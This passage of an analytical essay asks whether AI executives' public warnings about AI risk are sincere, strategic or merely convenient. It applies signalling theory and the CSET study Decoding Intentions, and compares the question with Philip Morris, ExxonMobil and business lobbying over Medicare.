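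Amodei has expressed a view close to the convenient one. He wrote in late November that the risks depend on the societies that govern AI as well as on its developers, and that "with the right choices, we can make them very small", according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). He added that AI systems could be the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This is more modest than "safest in our hands", since he gives governments a part too. It may also be true. Surgeons rightly think that surgery is dangerous and that surgeons should do it, but they have their patients' outcomes as evidence. No AI company has a comparable record of averting catastrophes.

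Interest does not push every estimate in the same direction. One would expect it to depend on what the executive is judging:

| What the executive is judging | Likely direction | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How powerful AI will be in a few years | Overstate | Power attracts investors and recruits |
| The danger of a rival's model, or of freely downloadable ones | Overstate | Rules against them would remove competition |
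| The danger of the company's own model, already on sale | Understate | Customers may leave, and victims may sue |
| The danger of the company's next model | Understate | A strict rule could delay its release |
| The danger of AI in general, for a company that sells chips to every developer | Understate | A slowdown would reduce orders |

Comparisons between people with different interests can test these expectations. Even an executive who owned no shares would be inclined to understate the risk from their own company, because few people want to think that their own work puts their children in danger. A person can also make several of these errors at once and feel no contradiction, because AI in general could be dangerous even if their own model were fairly safe.

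### Founders who already believed it

The people who founded safety-minded AI companies may have already held the beliefs that made doing so reasonable, rather than adopting them out of self-interest. Someone who thought AI was harmless would have had little reason to start a company devoted to its safety, and someone who thought any powerful AI would kill everyone would have refused to build it.

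Selection of this kind can fill an industry with sincere people who are wrong. Suppose a new company would raise the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points, and 100 people try to estimate its effect. Their estimates are unbiased, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three points. About 25 of them will conclude that the company would make the world safer, and on average those 25 will think it lowers the risk by about 1.8 points. If only people who reach that conclusion become founders, every founder will sincerely believe that the company reduces a risk it actually increases.

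Selection would continue after the company opened, because employees who stop believing that the company makes the world safer are more likely to leave, as Coxon did at Anthropic in September. After each departure, the remaining staff agree with each other a little more. Their shares, their colleagues and their years of arguing for the belief in public also help keep them convinced. A founder may therefore have come to the belief honestly but kept it because it was convenient.

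To show how much selection contributes, we would need a record of what founders believed before they had companies. There is a little evidence for selection in Amodei's case, because the 2017 podcast shows that he was worried about a race before he had his own company, although his job at OpenAI already gave him a stake of a kind. But the worry is only half of the convenient belief. The other half is that the world is better off if Anthropic competes at the frontier, and an observer would most like to find written evidence of that belief from before 2021.

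### Karpf's argument and Amodei's reply

Karpf accepts that Amodei means what he says, but does not give Altman or Musk the same credit. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and that his concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". His evidence in September was that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. He compares Amodei to the effective altruists, who set out to do as much good as possible and, as he tells it, eventually decided the best way was to buy themselves a castle. He expects Amodei to revise his proposals whenever they hinder Anthropic.

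In a newsletter the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) put the conclusion more strongly, writing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned". Karpf argues that the industry therefore can't be relied on to restrain itself, however decent its leaders are. Karpf's example is the embedded evaluators that Amodei wants. In Karpf's view, bank supervisors are effective because a government can impose heavy fines, whereas an evaluator who works at Anthropic but earns a fraction of what its staff do, with no government behind them, would eventually apply for a job there.

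The listing is weaker evidence than Karpf suggests. If Amodei believes that a careful company does the most good when it leads, he would list the company to raise money no matter how frightened he was. But Kunda would also expect someone with a stake in the conclusion to build a respectable case like this one, so the listing fits both possibilities.

"Cannot be aligned" also goes too far, as Karpf's own remedy shows. He wants governments to hold AI companies liable when their products hack websites, and predicts that the companies would then slow down to avoid ruinous fines. That would align concern with interest by changing the interest from outside. His argument is more convincing as a claim that the two will not stay aligned on their own, which does not require deciding whether Amodei is a good man. It also applies to critics such as Karpf, whose newsletter ends by asking readers to preorder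 his book about how Silicon Valley sells the future.

Amodei has since answered a similar suspicion from another critic, who campaigns for stronger AI laws. In a post in early December, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) published in Chinese, he concedes that Anthropic is not free of bias. But he says it tries to advocate what it really thinks will work, even when that looks bad, and he asks critics not to automatically dismiss its views as corporate interest.

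Amodei gives the example of a law that could either let officials block the release of a model at will or make them follow a set procedure and justify each decision, perhaps in court. He thinks the blanket power may turn out laxer, even though it sounds stricter and a company would seem to have a selfish reason to oppose it. Having to defend its decisions makes an agency rigorous, and without that requirement it can become careless about what it approves.

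This is a serious argument, and experience of training and releasing models may well help someone see it. It also leads to the rule a company would probably prefer. Someone with no stake could have found the same argument, but might have spent as long looking for arguments on the other side. Amodei also recalls reading economic theory in 2024 to judge whether the fear of regulatory capture was justified. He decided that capture was real in some industries, but that critics' use of the idea against AI regulation made almost no sense. He may be right about that too, but he was judging a charge against companies like his own.

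In the lawsuit experiments, knowing about the bias did not help the students, but listing the weaknesses in their own case did. This suggests that a general admission like Amodei's "We are not free of bias" probably does little to correct the bias. He has also made specific admissions, such as that leading speeds up the whole field. In the December post he admits mistakes in Anthropic's draft of a federal law, but these are mistakes of execution and don't challenge the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race.

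### Why tests for lying are not enough

Most attempts to check an executive's sincerity test for lying. People compare private emails with public speeches, ask former colleagues what the executive says informally, or watch for signs of discomfort in interviews. An executive who believes a warning because it is convenient passes all of these tests, because they aren't hiding a different belief.

Suppose an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to be a believer whose view isn't influenced by self-interest, a believer whose view is, or someone who doesn't believe the warning. Leaked emails then show the executive expressing the same fears in private. If either kind of believer would write such emails with probability 0.9, and an unbeliever with probability 0.2, the chance that the executive is an unbeliever falls from 33% to 10%, and the chance of each kind of believer rises to 45%.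 The emails are good evidence against lying, but they don't help distinguish between the two kinds of believer, because both were equally likely to write them.

Even how executives invest their own money may not show whether they believe a warning because of the evidence or because it is convenient. Schwardmann and colleagues describe an experiment on financial advice in which some of 99 participants earned a commission for recommending a particular asset. These advisers were 17 percentage points more likely than the others to buy the asset themselves. An executive who keeps every share in a company they call the safest in the industry could likewise have come to believe that claim because it benefits them.

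The two believers differ in whether their belief would change if their interests did. If the company began to profit from the opposite view, a motivated believer would probably find good reasons, over time, to adopt it. The other would keep giving the same warning even if it lost the company money.

A belief shaped by someone's interests may change slowly after those interests are gone. At two of the debating competitions, Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters about the same facts again on the second day, when they no longer had a side to defend on most of the motions. The bias was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates. An executive who keeps defending an AI company after leaving it may likewise be repeating a habit, so a belief that lasts a few months after the interest ends is only modest evidence that the interest never shaped it.

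## What would an observation have to be like to separate the readings?

An observation that separates the two readings must be much more likely if the warnings are sincere than if they are strategic, or the reverse. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem since the 1970s in job applicants, insurance customers and governments close to war, all of whom know something about themselves that others want to know.

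### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. It can still be informative. A taxi driver believes a passenger who names her destination, because she has no reason to lie. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe two extremes: a speaker who wants the same thing as the listener can reveal everything, while a listener learns nothing useful from a speaker whose interests are directly opposed.

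In Crawford and Sobel's model (*Strategic Information Transmission*, 1982), a speaker who knows something sends a message to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. If they want somewhat different things, the message reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The more alike their preferences are, the more the listener can learn.

Suppose the danger of AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only an executive knows what it is. A legislator wants a rule exactly as strict as the danger warrants. The executive wants it stricter by 0.1, because strict rules hurt a rival. If the legislator believed whatever number the executive gave, the executive would add 0.1 to it. The legislator knows this, so exact numbers are useless, but two vaguer messages still work:

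- "The danger is low" means that it is below 0.3, and the legislator sets the strictness at 0.15.
- "The danger is high" means that it is above 0.3, and the legislator sets the strictness at 0.65.

The executive has no reason to lie about which message is true. If the danger is 0.3, they want a strictness of 0.4, halfway between the two rules, so they have no preference between them. Below 0.3 they prefer the weaker rule, and above it the stricter one. But if the executive wanted a strictness at least 0.25 above the danger, the legislator could learn nothing from what they said.

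"Low" is also the more precise message here, because it narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, while "high" narrows it only to a range of 0.7. So an executive who profits from strict rules gives more information by playing the danger down than by warning about it.

Statements about sincerity are less informative than statements about danger. Sincere and strategic executives both benefit if people think they are sincere, so either would say "we are really worried". Warnings of danger do harm an executive's interests somewhat, but the harm is usually small and hard to see.

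### Costly signals

Actions can be more informative than words, but expense alone does not make them informative. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who cannot tell productive applicants, worth 2 to the firm, from unproductive ones, worth 1. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that level costs an unproductive applicant *y\** and a productive one half as much, because productive applicants find studying easier.

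Education therefore raises anyone's wage by 1. Unproductive applicants will not get it if *y\** is more than 1, and productive ones will as long as *y\** is less than 2. When *y\** is between 1 and 2, only the productive applicants study, so the employer can tell the groups apart even though the education in this model teaches them nothing useful.

This is a *costly signal*, an act that informs observers because only one type of actor would find it worthwhile. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains the Nobel prize Spence shared that year, emphasises that signalling works only if the cost differs enough between types. Even expensive education would reveal nothing if it cost both types the same.

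For AI companies, it is easier to put the difference in the benefit. Suppose an act of caution costs a company *c* and earns it a reputation worth *r* with customers, recruits and governments. A company that cares about the risk values the act by a further *v*. A company that does not care will act only if *r* is greater than *c*, and one that cares will act if *r* + *v* is greater than *c*. The act therefore separates them when

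*r* < *c* < *r* + *v*

Take an act that costs $200 million and is worth a further $300 million to a company that cares:

| Value of the reputation (*r*) | Company that does not care | Company that cares | Does the act separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Would lose $150 million, so refuses | Gains $150 million, so acts | Yes |
| $250 million | Gains $50 million, so acts | Gains $350 million, so acts | No |

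The company spends $200 million in both rows, and newspapers would report the same sacrifice, but in the second row it would be worthless as evidence. An act can also be too expensive to separate the readings. If it cost $400 million and the reputation were worth $50 million, even the company that cares would refuse, so a refusal would not show indifference.

Outsiders rarely know *r*, and the company itself may have only a rough idea. An observer who thinks $50 million and $250 million are equally likely should expect that a company that cares will act in either case, and that one that doesn't care will act half the time. Seeing the company act therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability that it cares from 50% to 67%.

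Observers' beliefs also affect *r*. If everyone began to accept a certain sacrifice as proof of concern, a reputation for making it would be worth more, and unconcerned companies would start making it too.

Even a sacrifice that meets the condition shows only that a company cares about the risk, and a motivated believer may care as much as anyone.

### Paying now or promising to pay later

Many of the companies' safety measures are promises about what they will do later. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) described two ways a national leader can make a threat or promise believable. Leaders can *sink costs* by paying for something straight away, such as mobilising troops, or *tie their hands* with a public commitment, so that their own citizens will punish them if they back down. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff by either method, although he admitted that the reasoning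 behind this result does not seem to hold in every real case.

A promise binds a company only as strongly as the penalty for breaking it. Suppose a company promises to delay any model that fails a safety test. One fails, and delaying it would cost $200 million, while breaking the promise would cost $100 million in lost trust. A company that does not care about safety breaks the promise. A company that also values the added safety from a delay at $300 million keeps it, because breaking it would cost $400 million in all.

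Observers therefore learn much more when a model fails the test and the company has to choose whether to keep its promise than when the company makes the promise. If the chance of a failed test is 10%, a company that intends to break its word expects to lose only $10 million by promising, and the good publicity may easily be worth more than that.

Patell and Guest (2026) describe two further problems in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, but companies' promises have the same weaknesses. One is that the stakes may grow. An aggressive government could behave well until it had overwhelming power and then break its word, so the penalty for breaking it has to exceed what the government could gain at that point. In the company example, if the models became so valuable that the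 delay cost $2 billion, even the company that cares would break its promise.

The standard models also assume that an actor's type never changes, but governments and companies change leaders, and leaders change their minds. A safety commitment from 2023 may be good evidence of what an executive cared about then but poor evidence of what that person, or a successor, cares about now. So a broken promise does not prove that the executive was insincere when making it.

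### Screening and statements against interest

A company that volunteers a sacrifice can choose whichever one hurts it least and looks best, and the public never hears about the ones it rejected. *Screening* avoids this because the observer chooses the test. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of an insurer that cannot tell which customers are likely to have accidents. The insurer offers full cover at a high premium and partial cover at a low one. Customers who expect accidents buy full cover and the others accept partial cover, so they all reveal their risk by choosing.

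Legislators test companies' motives, usually without meaning to, whenever they propose a rule and the companies have to support it, oppose it or stay silent. To test for regulatory capture, a legislator could draft two bills that required the same safety tests of the most capable models, and add to one of them a flat $5 million annual fee for every developer. Because the fee would make nobody safer, a company that wanted only safety would have no reason to prefer the bill that included it, but a company that wanted to keep out start-ups would.

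Real bills differ in dozens of ways, so a company can nearly always find a respectable objection to one it dislikes. Supporting a bill can also be cheap. If a rule would cost a company $200 million, but the company's endorsement only raises the chance of passage from 5% to 6%, the endorsement has an expected cost of $2 million. Support is most informative when the vote is close and the company has influence over it.

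Courts use a related idea when they decide which statements to trust. US federal courts generally exclude statements made outside court if a party offers them as proof of what was said. One exception applies when the speaker cannot testify and the statement was so damaging to their money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception to the remarks that damage the speaker. If someone confesses to a crime and also blames an accomplice, the confession does not make the accusation admissible.

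Readers of executives' essays could do the same. Amodei's concession that leading speeds up the whole field deserves more trust than his conclusion that the world needs a careful company in the lead, because the concession weakens the case for Anthropic. If readers don't judge the two separately, a few frank admissions can make a self-serving conclusion look more reliable than it is.

Whether a statement is against an executive's interest depends on what that interest is. An executive who calls their own model dangerous may lose customers and invite lawsuits, which makes the statement believable. But if calling a model dangerous advertises its power, as Serazio argues, the same statement serves the company. A critic has to decide which effect is larger before using the statement as evidence.

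### *Decoding Intentions*

*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, is the best-known study to apply these ideas to AI companies. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and new technology, published it in October 2023. Toner was CSET's director of strategy and also sat on OpenAI's board.

The study defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if they back down. That describes tied hands well, but a company that has sunk a cost has paid whether it backs down or not. The study's list of types is more useful than its definition. It comes from Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, who noticed that Fearon's two types differ both in when the sender pays and in whether the price depends on what the sender does later. Combining these two differences gives four types, for which CSET suggests examples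 in AI:

| Type | When the sender pays | Does the price depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building facilities to test AI |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking the commitment | Promising in public to test and evaluate models |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing to verify what AI systems do |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender can offset the cost later | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

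Real acts often combine several types. A company that admits outside evaluators takes on a continuing risk that they will find something embarrassing. It also makes the arrangement hard to end, because people would notice if it threw them out.

Quek tested how convincing each type of signal is in four experiments with 1,707 American adults. Participants read about a country that threatened war over a piece of territory, and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. The threat's cost to the country was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. For three of the types, a low cost was no more convincing than no cost, and only a high cost raised credibility. Reducible costs raised credibility even when they were low. These results show what people find convincing, which may differ from what is informative. A strategic company could use them to find the least costly gesture that the public would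 believe.

*Decoding Intentions* contrasts OpenAI with Anthropic. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card describing the model's risks and the tests it had gone through. Researchers liked the card, but according to the study, it did less to show the public that OpenAI was committed to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be a low-key preview, but its success made rivals hurry, and Google set up a fast track through its own safety and ethics reviews.

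Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similarly capable. The study classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost that made its commitment to safety more credible. Amodei has since said on a podcast, according to NDTV, that Anthropic had an early version of Claude before ChatGPT came out in 2022, and held it back because a release might start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the race had already started. He called the delay "very commercially expensive" and thought Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

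If Anthropic expected to lose the consumer market, the delay is strong evidence for the sincere reading. But *c* in the separation condition is the cost a company expects when it decides. In 2022 even OpenAI did not foresee how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may have thought it was giving up far less than it did. Amodei also has an interest in describing the sacrifice as large. The value of *r* is just as uncertain, because Anthropic recruits people who care about safety and may have gained more from restraint than another company would.

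Two details of Claude's delayed release favour the sincere reading. Publicity is a less likely motive for quietly holding back a product than for a grand announcement, because a company gets little credit for the delay until people hear about it. Releasing Claude after a rival had released its own product also fits a wish to avoid starting a race, since by then further delay could no longer prevent one. The delay is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but without knowing what Anthropic expected to lose and gain, an observer should probably not give it a likelihood ratio much above 2.

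In an email to colleagues seen by The New York Times, Altman complained that the study seemed to criticise OpenAI's safety work while praising Anthropic's, and said he had reprimanded Toner. According to Futurism, he thought the study put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a report in The New Yorker, based on an unnamed source, that he then set board members against each other to force Toner out. The board dismissed Altman in November, and he returned within five days after employees revolted. Axios (2023) described the study as one source of the tension between him and the board.

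The dispute suggests that Altman thought a reputation for safety was valuable to OpenAI, especially with regulators. In terms of the separation condition, *r* was not small. The dispute is weaker evidence of whether he cared about safety, because a sincere chief executive might also be angry if a director publicly criticised the company during a federal investigation. If The New Yorker's source was right, the episode is better evidence of how Altman deals with opponents than of what he believes about AI.

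### What each reading predicts

Four kinds of evidence could in principle distinguish sincere warnings from strategic ones. The table also shows what to expect from an executive whose belief is genuine but convenient.

| Evidence | Sincere reading | Strategic reading | Genuine but convenient belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice | Some sacrifices that cost more than they earn, including ones the company does not publicise | Only sacrifices that pay for themselves | Real sacrifices, though rarely of the company's lead |
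| Consistency across audiences | Much the same estimate of the danger for investors, staff and legislators | More danger for legislators, less for customers | Much the same estimate for everyone |
| Responses to binding rules | Support for some rules that would hurt the company | Support for rules that hurt rivals more, and resistance to the rest | Honest objections, mostly to rules that would hurt the company |
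| Change when interests change | The warnings continue until the evidence changes | The warnings soon change | The belief gradually changes |

These are tendencies, and finding an inconsistency can tell an observer much more than finding none, because a competent strategist knows that emails leak and will try to say the same thing to everyone. Suppose sincere executives are consistent 90% of the time and strategic ones 60% of the time. An observer who starts from even odds should raise the chance of sincerity to 60% after finding an executive consistent, and lower it to 20% after finding an inconsistency. The inconsistency has to be about the danger itself, since an honest person may stress different things to an investor and a senator.

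Only the last row clearly distinguishes a motivated believer from one who followed the evidence. But it requires an executive's interests to change independently of the evidence, and in AI the two often change together. A more capable model makes a company more valuable and also provides more evidence of what such models can do, so an executive who changes their mind after building one may be responding to either. The cleanest comparison would be with someone who saw the same model and had nothing to gain from it.

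## How was the same question answered for other industries?

Researchers have had to work out whether a cigarette maker, an oil company and US employers' groups meant what they said in public. In all three cases they relied partly on private papers or conversations, some of which took decades to come out. They also learned more than one might expect from public statements by comparing what the same people said at different times or to different audiences.

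### Philip Morris and tobacco regulation

In August 1996 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed the authority to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 they won in the Supreme Court. Soon afterwards Philip Morris began asking Congress to give the FDA some of the power the court had denied it.

Philip Morris was open about its self-interest, though to an outsider this might have looked like a costly signal because the company seemed to be giving up a legal victory. It said in June 2000 that the industry would benefit from knowing what the rules were, and in March 2001 it published a paper listing the limits it wanted on the FDA's powers. From the public record alone, a careful reader could have concluded that the company wanted mild regulation for business reasons, but could not have known how much it expected to gain or which terms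 it would never accept.

*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) answered both questions using the company's own documents, which a 1998 settlement with 46 states had made public. McDaniel and Malone retrieved more than 18,000 documents and found about 3,000 relevant, most of them from 2000 and 2001.

In March 2001 Steve Parrish, a senior vice president, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make the public see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate company. In a poll that month, the share of people with an unfavourable view of the company fell from 50% to 35% when they learned that it supported FDA regulation. The company also thought some regulation was inevitable and expected a milder law from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. In the separation condition from the previous section,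 *r* was large and *c* was small, so even a company with no interest in anyone's health would have asked for regulation.

Philip Morris also commissioned 12 focus groups to test its explanations. Participants found business reasons for supporting regulation more believable than moral ones. So the company was open about its self-interest partly because people would believe that explanation. This is a reason to be cautious about trusting an executive more for admitting a commercial motive.

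The papers also show that the company would not accept losing federal preemption. An existing federal law on cigarette labels overrode state laws on the same matter, and courts had read it as blocking some lawsuits against manufacturers. When a senator's staff drafted an FDA bill that would have repealed this protection, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would "do everything in our power to kill this bill". The public paper of 2001 did not mention this condition.

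That threat is better evidence of motive than Parrish's speech. An executive who privately hoped to save lives might still talk to a board about business, because that is what boards want to hear. The threat shows that Philip Morris preferred no law to one that exposed it to more lawsuits. The timing of the change is evidence too. In 1998, according to Anne Landman, who wrote about the papers for the website PR Watch, a company lawyer recommended supporting regulation as a way to preserve the status quo. Philip Morris was then still arguing in court that the FDA had no authority over cigarettes.

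This does not prove that FDA regulation was a bad idea, though the company's market research gave some reason for caution. UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005) reports that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe cigarettes can be safe.

### ExxonMobil and climate science

After journalists published internal Exxon papers on climate change, the company accused them of cherry-picking and invited the public to read all the documents. Supran and Oreskes (2017) accepted the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, analysing 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 New York Times advertorials (paid advertisements written like opinion articles).

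One of the two researchers coded every document, labeling each relevant passage by whether it acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused. These labels determined the document's overall position. Both researchers independently coded a random sample of 36 documents and agreed on the overall position in 89% of cases. They excused doubts expressed up to 1990 about whether the planet was warming, and up to 1995 about whether humans were the cause, because they considered such doubts reasonable until the UN's climate panel reached its conclusions on each point in those years.

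Among the ExxonMobil documents that took a position, 83% of the peer-reviewed publications and 80% of the internal papers acknowledged human-caused climate change. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public.

ExxonMobil attacked the study immediately, according to Mulvey's *ExxonMobil Attacks New Study That Exposes Its Climate Deception…Again* (2017), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The journal that had published the study also ran a critical comment, which the two researchers answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020).

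The method is open to objections. All but two of the internal papers date from before the UN panel's 1990 report. Without the allowance for reasonable doubt, only 17% of the internal papers that took a position simply acknowledged human-caused warming, while 61% mixed acknowledgement with doubt. The papers therefore do not show that the company was privately certain of what it publicly denied. The study also treats Exxon and Mobil as one company, although they did not merge until 1999 and Mobil paid for some of the most sceptical advertisements. A contradiction between an Exxon memo and a Mobil advertisement does not show that either company was dishonest.

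The peer-reviewed publications are more damaging because they contradicted advertorials published in the same years, during the late 1990s and early 2000s. Anyone with access to a good library could have compared the two at the time.

### Support for a carbon tax

In January 2009 ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, publicly backed a tax on carbon emissions. Twelve years later a reporter from Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, posed as a recruitment consultant and recorded a video call with Keith McCoy, a senior Exxon lobbyist. In Unearthed's *Inside Exxon's playbook*, McCoy says that nobody is going to propose such a tax, "but it gives us a talking point".

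A company risks nothing by endorsing a tax that has no chance of passing. Companies that want the tax and companies that dread it can both endorse it, so the endorsement is almost no evidence of what a company wants.

The endorsement may even be profitable. Suppose a different climate bill would cost a company $2 billion and has a 30% chance of passing. If the company can reduce that chance to 25% by telling legislators that it prefers a tax, it saves an expected $100 million. The endorsement costs it nothing as long as the tax has no chance of passing.

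Something like this may have happened in 2009, when Tillerson presented the tax as an alternative to cap and trade, a stricter system that the incoming Obama administration planned. In 2013, after the cap and trade bill had failed, he said that he "would not support putting a carbon tax in place today" because technology and less intrusive policies could still achieve a lot. But a company that had supported the tax only to fight cap and trade would also have dropped it at about that time. Tillerson dropped it in public, eight years before the recording.

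The recording is weaker evidence than it first appears. McCoy also promised Exxon would help with a real bill if anyone put one forward, according to Axios' *Exxon lobbyists' unfiltered climate remarks caught on video by Greenpeace* (2021). Darren Woods, by then Exxon's chief executive, apologised for the remarks and said McCoy had played no part in developing the company's policies. House Oversight Committee Republicans (2021) asked Greenpeace for the full unedited video so that people could judge the remarks in context. McCoy may also have wanted to sound shrewd to someone he took for a recruiter. He revealed how a lobbyist used the policy, but the company's leaders may have adopted it for other reasons.

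### Employers and Medicare

Employers' groups in the United States have often announced support for new social programmes shortly before Congress passed them. The political scientist Peter Swenson thinks much of this support was real. He argues that large firms that already paid for pensions and other benefits wanted the government to take over the cost so that they could compete with smaller firms that provided none. Karpf makes a similar argument about Amodei and mandatory testing.

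Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, replied that a group that expects to lose may support the least bad law it can get, which is hard to distinguish from genuine support. They call this difficulty the "problem of preferences". Their main example is the Social Security Act of 1935. Marion Folsom, an Eastman Kodak executive who sat on a council advising on the law, estimated that only about 5% of employers favoured anything like it. Many of those who supported it did so because they feared something worse. Swenson answered that employers had also expressed support for such laws in private, where they presumably had less reason to pretend.

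Broockman (2012), in *The “Problem of Preferences”*, tested whether groups' stated positions on Medicare, the government health insurance for older Americans that became law in 1965, were sincere or strategic. He compared what the same groups said before and after the law became likely to pass. This method works best when an event changes a law's chances without changing what the law would do. The election of November 1964 gave the Democrats so many seats that people in Washington came to regard Medicare as certain, but it did not change how many old people lacked insurance or what the programme would cost employers. A group that judged Medicare on its merits therefore had no reason to change its mind.

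The two main business groups, the National Association of Manufacturers and the US Chamber of Commerce, nevertheless changed their public positions. In January 1964 a Chamber representative told Congress that "we do not need social security medicine". In May 1965 he agreed that some retired people had trouble paying for hospital care, and argued that larger cash benefits were the best way to help them.

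A change like this shows that at least one of the positions was strategic, but not which one. The groups might have liked Medicare all along and opposed it in 1964 to win concessions. Broockman therefore looked at their private records. Minutes of a manufacturers' meeting later in November 1964 describe the new political environment as unfavourable and recommend backing a more limited plan by Republican congressman John Byrnes in case Medicare proved inevitable. In a January 1965 poll by the association, members almost unanimously opposed Medicare in any form.

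Private papers can mislead too. In February 1965 an employee of the manufacturers' association wrote to Byrnes that industry could strongly support five features of his plan. Swenson read this letter as evidence that business wanted what Congress passed, but Broockman points out that the employee was comparing all five features with the Johnson administration's proposal, which the association expected to pass otherwise. He compares the letter to one asking a dentist for a less painful root canal, which would not prove that the patient wanted one.

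Byrnes privately conceded that his plan had no chance. He wanted Republicans to have something to propose, and to be able to say "we told you so" if Medicare went badly. But in March 1965 the Democratic chairman of his committee, Wilbur Mills, unexpectedly added the plan to the administration's bill. Byrnes struggled to argue against his own idea, and the plan became law as Medicare Part B, which pays for visits to the doctor. Supporting a proposal carries little risk only while it has no chance of passing, so legislators who doubt a company's support for a rule can try to pass it and see what the company does.

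The dispute continued. Swenson argued in *Misrepresented Interests* that the official positions of national business organisations are a poor guide to what businesses thought. The historian Chapin (2019) agreed that trade associations often opposed reform without strong support from their members. Broockman had conceded that the two groups might not represent all businesses, but his poll of the manufacturers is hard to reconcile with the idea that their leaders opposed Medicare without members' support. His evidence is convincing about the organisations he studied but less so about business as a whole.

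### Do AI companies reverse the tobacco strategy?

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that studies automated decision-making, has compared AI executives with the tobacco industry. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with a meeting at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, where cigarette executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives have done something radically new by distracting politicians with future dangers and presenting themselves as the only people who can control the technology.

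The contrast with 1953 is fair, but Philip Morris later found advantages in admitting danger. In 1997, after years of denials by the industry, it conceded that smoking was addictive under some definitions. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* finds that the company's leaders came to see the admission as beneficial. When the company campaigned for FDA regulation, it also presented cigarettes as a risky product that informed adults choose to use. This supports Kayser-Bril's suspicion that a company can gain by calling its own product dangerous, though the strategy is older than he thinks.

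Philip Morris also made its admission in different circumstances, after heavy legal losses and when the evidence against cigarettes was overwhelming. No court had forced AI executives to warn of extinction in 2023, and the evidence for that danger was and still is disputed. Legal pressure therefore cannot explain their warnings, so a critic has to show that the warnings brought some other benefit.

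Kayser-Bril relies mainly on timing. He notes that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023, four months after the extinction statement, the president of the European Commission repeated its words, and she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI law. This suggests that the warnings influenced politicians, but the executives may not have intended the result. Hacker and Pierson caution against treating a policy that suits business as proof that business brought it about. Kayser-Bril offers no internal document from an AI company, and he marks his account of the executives' motives as a guess with "perhaps" and "more likely".

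A memo in which a cigarette executive worried about cancer would have damaged a company that publicly denied the danger. A similar memo about extinction from an AI executive would support the view that the warnings are sincere. To show that AI companies have reversed the tobacco strategy, Kayser-Bril needs evidence that their executives are less worried in private than in public.

He does point to a more promising test. In a trial in March 2026, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. An AI company would fit his account well if it treated uncertain evidence of a future catastrophe as a reason to act but demanded near-proof that its current chatbots cause harm. The comparison would have to allow for the size of each harm, since it can be reasonable to act on weaker evidence when far more people might die.

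### How long the answers took

| Case | Evidence that did most to reveal the motive | Time from the public position to the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris backs FDA regulation, 2000 | Internal papers that a legal settlement made public | 5 years |
| Exxon and Mobil advertorials, 1989–2004 | The companies' own scientific publications, with internal papers | 13 to 28 years |
| ExxonMobil backs a carbon tax, 2009 | The chief executive's reversal in 2013 and a secret recording in 2021 | 4 to 12 years |
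| Business groups soften on Medicare, 1964–65 | Statements before and after an election, with minutes and private letters | About 47 years |

Even the quickest full analysis took five years, far longer than the six to twelve months in Amodei's September warning. It also depended on a settlement that forced companies to open their files.

Outsiders know much less about AI companies than researchers now know about tobacco companies. Litigation against cigarette makers released more than 14 million internal documents, according to *A case study of Philip Morris’s involvement in smoking cessation* (2017), and anyone can search them online. No AI company has had to open its files on a similar scale. The available evidence consists of some emails and testimony from lawsuits, a few leaks to journalists, and the accounts of people who have resigned.

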